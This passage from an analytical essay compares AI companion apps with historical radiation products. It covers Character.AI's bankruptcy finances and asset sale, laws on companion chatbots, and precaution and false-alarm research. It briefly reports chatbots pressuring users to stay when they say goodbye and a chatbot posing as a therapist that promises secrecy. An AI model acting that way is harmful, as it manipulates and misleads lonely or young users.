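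Farewells appeared in more than half of the longest conversations, so heavy users would encounter the tactic more often. Even for them, it would add about 15 seconds on average, so pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye does not explain why people spend hours in an app.

In a further experiment, the same tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, criticize it to others and hold the company legally liable. A company could drop such replies immediately and lose very little. The warm, eager manner that Kirk and colleagues tested would be much harder to give up, because people like it at first and it is present throughout the conversation.

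### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Users' attachment did not make Character.AI profitable. Its maker, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

*Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes the sworn account of the business that Adams gave the court. Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, and active users spent an average of two hours a day on it. In August 2026 it took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, and lost $8 to $9 million. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of the year, according to *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*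 (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the news site 404 Media.

Computing per user = $56.1 million ÷ 8 months ÷ 12 million = $0.58 a month

Revenue per user = $5.3 million ÷ 12 million = $0.44 a month

Character.ai spent more on computing alone than it earned. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that this cost rises with every conversation. A subscriber who pays a flat fee therefore becomes less profitable the more she talks, and the most dependent subscribers may be the least profitable. Bailey, by contrast, made more profit with every extra bottle of Radithor he sold.

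This restraint may not last. Apps earn more from advertising when people stay longer, and Character.AI's advertising revenue grew fivefold in 13 months. Its computing bill fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million in 2026, partly because it stopped building its own models and began adapting ones that anyone can download. Another owner could find long conversations profitable.

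It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed to Character.ai's bankruptcy. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company told the court legal costs had helped to bankrupt it, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators also scared off investors. The company depended on investors because it was losing $8 million a month. The legal and financial causes overlap much as they did for Radithor in 1930, when a federal complaint arrived at the start of the Depression.

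The app will probably outlast the company. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company's statement of 2 December 2026, names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the brand, apps and models, at just over $32 million. Investors valued the whole company at $1 billion in 2023. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, calls the main buyer a mystery company. The court still has to approve both sales at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete them at the end of the month.

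Dial painting in Ottawa, Illinois, likewise continued under a new firm after the Radium Dial Company closed. Bankruptcy law makes this easier. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows, so people with claims against the seller would generally have to seek payment from its remaining assets and the sale proceeds.

Forty-two attorneys general objected that Character.AI's asset auction would include, with no safeguards, private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that an earlier $10 million bid came from a company formed the day before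 and put no privacy limits on the buyer.

Under the deal announced in December, the new owner will not receive under-18s' accounts or data. It will receive adults' chats, so that those users can continue their conversations. Jones (2026) had asked the court, in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, to pause the sale until the court knew whether the company had collected its data lawfully. Jones quotes a chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised a tester that anything shared "stays just between you and me".

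### The law in December 2026

Companion apps face more law than any of the radiation products did at a comparable age.

| Place | Measure | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Law on AI companions | In force since November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help; remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human |
| California | SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a protocol for suicidal users; remind known minors to take breaks; keep sexual material from them |
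| California | Children's internet laws | Signed in September 2026 | Limits on chatbot sessions, among other measures |
| United States | GUARD Act | Bill introduced in October 2025 | Ban AI companions for minors and require age checks |
| European Union | AI Act | Ban on manipulation since February 2025 | No manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm |
| Australia | Online safety codes | Companion chatbots covered since March 2026 | Check ages before allowing sexual or self-harm material |
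| China | Draft rules on human-like AI | Published in December 2025 | No designing for dependence; a reminder after two hours of continuous use |

These measures came quickly. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death in October 2024, and New York's law was in force about a year later. By contrast, the first state ban on shoe-fitting fluoroscopes came nine years after the Detroit survey. Italy's data protection authority acted even earlier than New York, ordering Replika's maker in February 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to children.

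SB 243 also gives injured users a right to sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which the dial painters lacked. From July 2027, companies must tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports would be among the first public measurements of how companion apps perform in a crisis. The law defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, so it may also cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

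The rules do much less about dependence. Most deal with suicide, sexual material, age or telling people they are talking to a machine. An early version of SB 243 would have barred companies from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep people using an app, but legislators removed that provision. China's draft addressed dependence most directly, by forbidding companies to make it a design goal. The European ban sets a threshold of significant harm, which would be hard to prove for adults because the largest trial found no average effect on emotional health.

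California has since gone further. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a group of bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The laws aim to protect children, but not everyone supports them (Washenko, 2026, *CA governor signs 'landmark' laws on youth use of social media*). A year earlier, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, saying it might keep minors from using chatbots at all.

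There seems to be no federal statute on companion apps, so the federal government has relied on older powers. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The Commission issued the orders for a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. Both companies make general chatbots, so that inquiry covers much more than companionship.

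States can use older laws too. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint alleges that Character.AI had no parental controls and no effective way to keep out children under 13.

The claim that companion apps have weak regulators is therefore out of date where children are concerned. For adults it is still largely true.

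### What software changes

The third premise, that the same features will have the same effects, does not account for several differences between software and radium. Some make control easier and others make it harder.

A company can change an app for every user at once. On 29 October 2025 Character.AI said that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). The announcement came about a year after Garcia's lawsuit, whereas American shops kept the fluoroscope for about 12 years after the first published measurements. But Adams's declaration describes a process of several months, and the Kentucky Attorney General says the change "was not a complete ban". A year later, the app still had more than two million American accounts registered to minors, though many may have been dormant.

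Software can get worse just as fast. Character.AI added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and moved to cheaper models. A study that followed its users from June 2025 to June 2026 would have covered several different products, and its results might not apply to any of them. By contrast, Robley Evans and his successors could follow dial painters for sixty years because the radium a woman swallowed in 1918 was still the same substance in 1990.

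Exposure to companion apps is also harder to measure than exposure to radium. Harrison Martland needed only an electroscope and the painter's consent to detect radium in a painter's body, and U.S. Radium could not stop him. Companion apps have no unit of exposure equivalent to the microcurie. Hours of use are a poor substitute, because an hour of adventure role-play may affect a user very differently from an hour of messages begging the user not to leave.

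Conversation logs could make up for much of this. They record what an app wrote to a user and when, which is far more detail than anyone had about a child's X-ray exposure in a shoe shop. But the company holds the logs, so an outsider needs its cooperation, a court order or users who will share their own records. In the Character.AI sale, destroying the minors' chats would protect their privacy, but it could also eliminate some of the best evidence about how companion apps affect children.

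Some users would also lose something if companion apps were withdrawn. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users reported reactions like grief, according to earlier research that De Freitas and colleagues describe. The loss of the fluoroscope seems to have caused no similar reaction. Companion apps can relieve loneliness for a short time, and a few users credit them with stopping suicidal thoughts. These benefits may be a good reason for an app to stay on sale, and the fluoroscope had no comparable defence.

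Substitution may help less with companion apps than it did with radium paint, which manufacturers replaced with less dangerous luminous materials. The obvious substitute for a companion app is a general chatbot, and general chatbots had also become more relationship-seeking by 2025. If Character.AI had shut down, many of its users might have become attached to another chatbot instead.

### Named children and unnamed adults

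The radiation cases suggest different outcomes for children and adults. Lip-pointing ended quickly because its victims were identifiable and reporters could visit them. Companion apps also have identifiable victims among children. Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta died, their parents sued, and dozens of attorneys general from both parties took up child safety. Whether or not an app caused either death, the analogy would lead us to expect fast action to protect children, which has happened.

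Adults who become dependent on companion apps are more like the fluoroscope's customers, because it is hard to trace the harm in any one person to the product. A trial can estimate how many people an eager chatbot affects but cannot identify which ones, and lonely users cannot tell whether the app caused their loneliness or they were lonely already. From the radiation cases, we would expect regulation of this harm to be delayed, and so far legislators have mostly not addressed adult dependence.

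Protecting children could even prolong the delay, much as the end of lip-pointing helped keep radium paint on the market. If teenagers can no longer chat with the apps, the most shocking cases should become rarer, and newspapers and legislators may lose interest in the rest. Protecting children would still be worthwhile if the harm to adults is small. That harm may be very small, in which case the argument's conclusion fails for adults too, because there is no harmful design to persist.

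The pattern could break if an adult user's suicide, well documented and with a damning transcript, moved legislators to protect adults as Setzer's case did for children. Fear of AI could also lead legislators to act without an identified victim, as fear of fallout may have done over colour televisions in 1968.

### Why these cases are a biased sample

Shoe-fitting fluoroscopes, radium tonics and radium paint are famous because they went badly, so they cannot show how often products with similar features go badly. Suppose, with invented figures, that experts raise early warnings about 100 such products. Seventy turn out to be harmless, 20 are dangerous but leave the market within a few years, and 10 are dangerous and stay for decades. A historian of regulatory failure would write about those 10 and leave out the other 90.

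Long delay among the products in the history book: 10 ÷ 10 = 100%

Long delay among the dangerous products: 10 ÷ 30 = 33%

Long delay among all the products with early warnings: 10 ÷ 100 = 10%

Someone who hears an early warning about a new product should start from the last figure, but history books give the first. Nobody knows the real numbers. Even the radiation cases vary somewhat, since Radithor and lip-pointing ended within a few years.

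A wider selection of radiation products would include the smoke detector. Any cancers it causes would appear late and be impossible to trace, and its makers profit from selling it. It has rightly stayed on sale for decades, because it prevents far more deaths than it could plausibly cause. We therefore couldn't distinguish a smoke detector from a fluoroscope just by knowing that a product has these features and has stayed on sale.

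Even before looking at any evidence about chatbots, someone who compares companion apps with radio will make a different forecast from someone who compares them with radium. Companion apps are a medium as much as a product, and earlier alarms about media have often looked excessive later. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben cites a 1941 report by the paediatrician Mary Preston that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Few people now think that radio crime drama damaged a generation. But the comparison with radio may be too reassuring, because a companion app can learn a child's name and ask the child to stay, which a radio serial could not do.

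### How common are false alarms?

If early warnings usually prove right, the bias in the sample matters less. Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner made the best-known attempt to check this in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm, meaning officials had acted against a minor or nonexistent risk. They found 88 and examined each one.

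Only four of the 88 cases counted as false alarms. One was saccharin, an artificial sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats by a process that does not seem to occur in people. Another was the American swine flu campaign of 1976, which vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The other two were the supposed danger of irradiated food to consumers and a blight of American maize. The remaining 84 included real risks, disputed risks, alarms that had led to no regulation, and cases in which removing one risk had created another. Hansen and colleagues concluded that fear of false alarms is not a good reason to reject precaution.

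Their work became part of a larger European Environment Agency project. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) collected histories of hazards, including asbestos and radiation, on which governments had acted too late. Critics objected that it left out false alarms, so the second volume (2013) included a chapter on them by Hansen and Tickner, based on the same 88 cases.

The review shows that most of the 88 accusations of false alarm were wrong or unproven. The figure of 4 out of 88 (about 5%) is not the false-alarm rate for warnings in general, because the review covered only warnings that had been called false alarms. Calculating that rate would require a list of all the warnings that officials acted on, which nobody has.

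The strict definition also lowers the count of regulatory false alarms. It excludes alarms that led to no regulation, though these still count against the experts who raised them. It also excludes disputed risks, and a ban can keep a risk in dispute permanently, because researchers can learn little more about people's exposure to a product once nobody uses it. A false alarm that gets a product removed may therefore never be identified.

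The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky reviewed a different set of cases, American health and environmental scares, in *But Is It True?* (1995) and judged that the evidence for most of them was weak. He also chose his cases, so his book may overstate how often warnings are wrong, just as the radiation cases may understate it. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to precaution itself, because regulation creates its own risks. Taking away a companion app could hurt a lonely person who has nothing to replace it.

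Random sampling would be a better method. In *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), Jonathan Wiener and colleagues compared American and European regulation using a list of nearly 3,000 risks and a random sample of 100 of them. They found much less difference in strictness than the famous cases had suggested. Someone could use a similar sample to count false alarms, which was not the purpose of their study.

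Regulators do not have to wait for such a count, because the confidence they need depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is right, *H* the harm that a rule prevents if it is, and *C* the cost of the rule if it is not. The rule is worth having when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + H)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule against manipulative goodbyes would prevent 20 units of harm if the warnings are right and cause 1 unit if they are wrong. Suppose also that a ban on companion apps for adults would prevent 100 units of harm but cause 150, because many people would lose a comfort they value.

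Rule on goodbyes: 1 ÷ (1 + 20) = 5%

Ban for adults: 150 ÷ (150 + 100) = 60%

These figures make the rule on goodbyes easy to support, because the experiment found that people stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than pleasure. Justifying the ban would require much better evidence of harm to adults than the month-long trials have produced.
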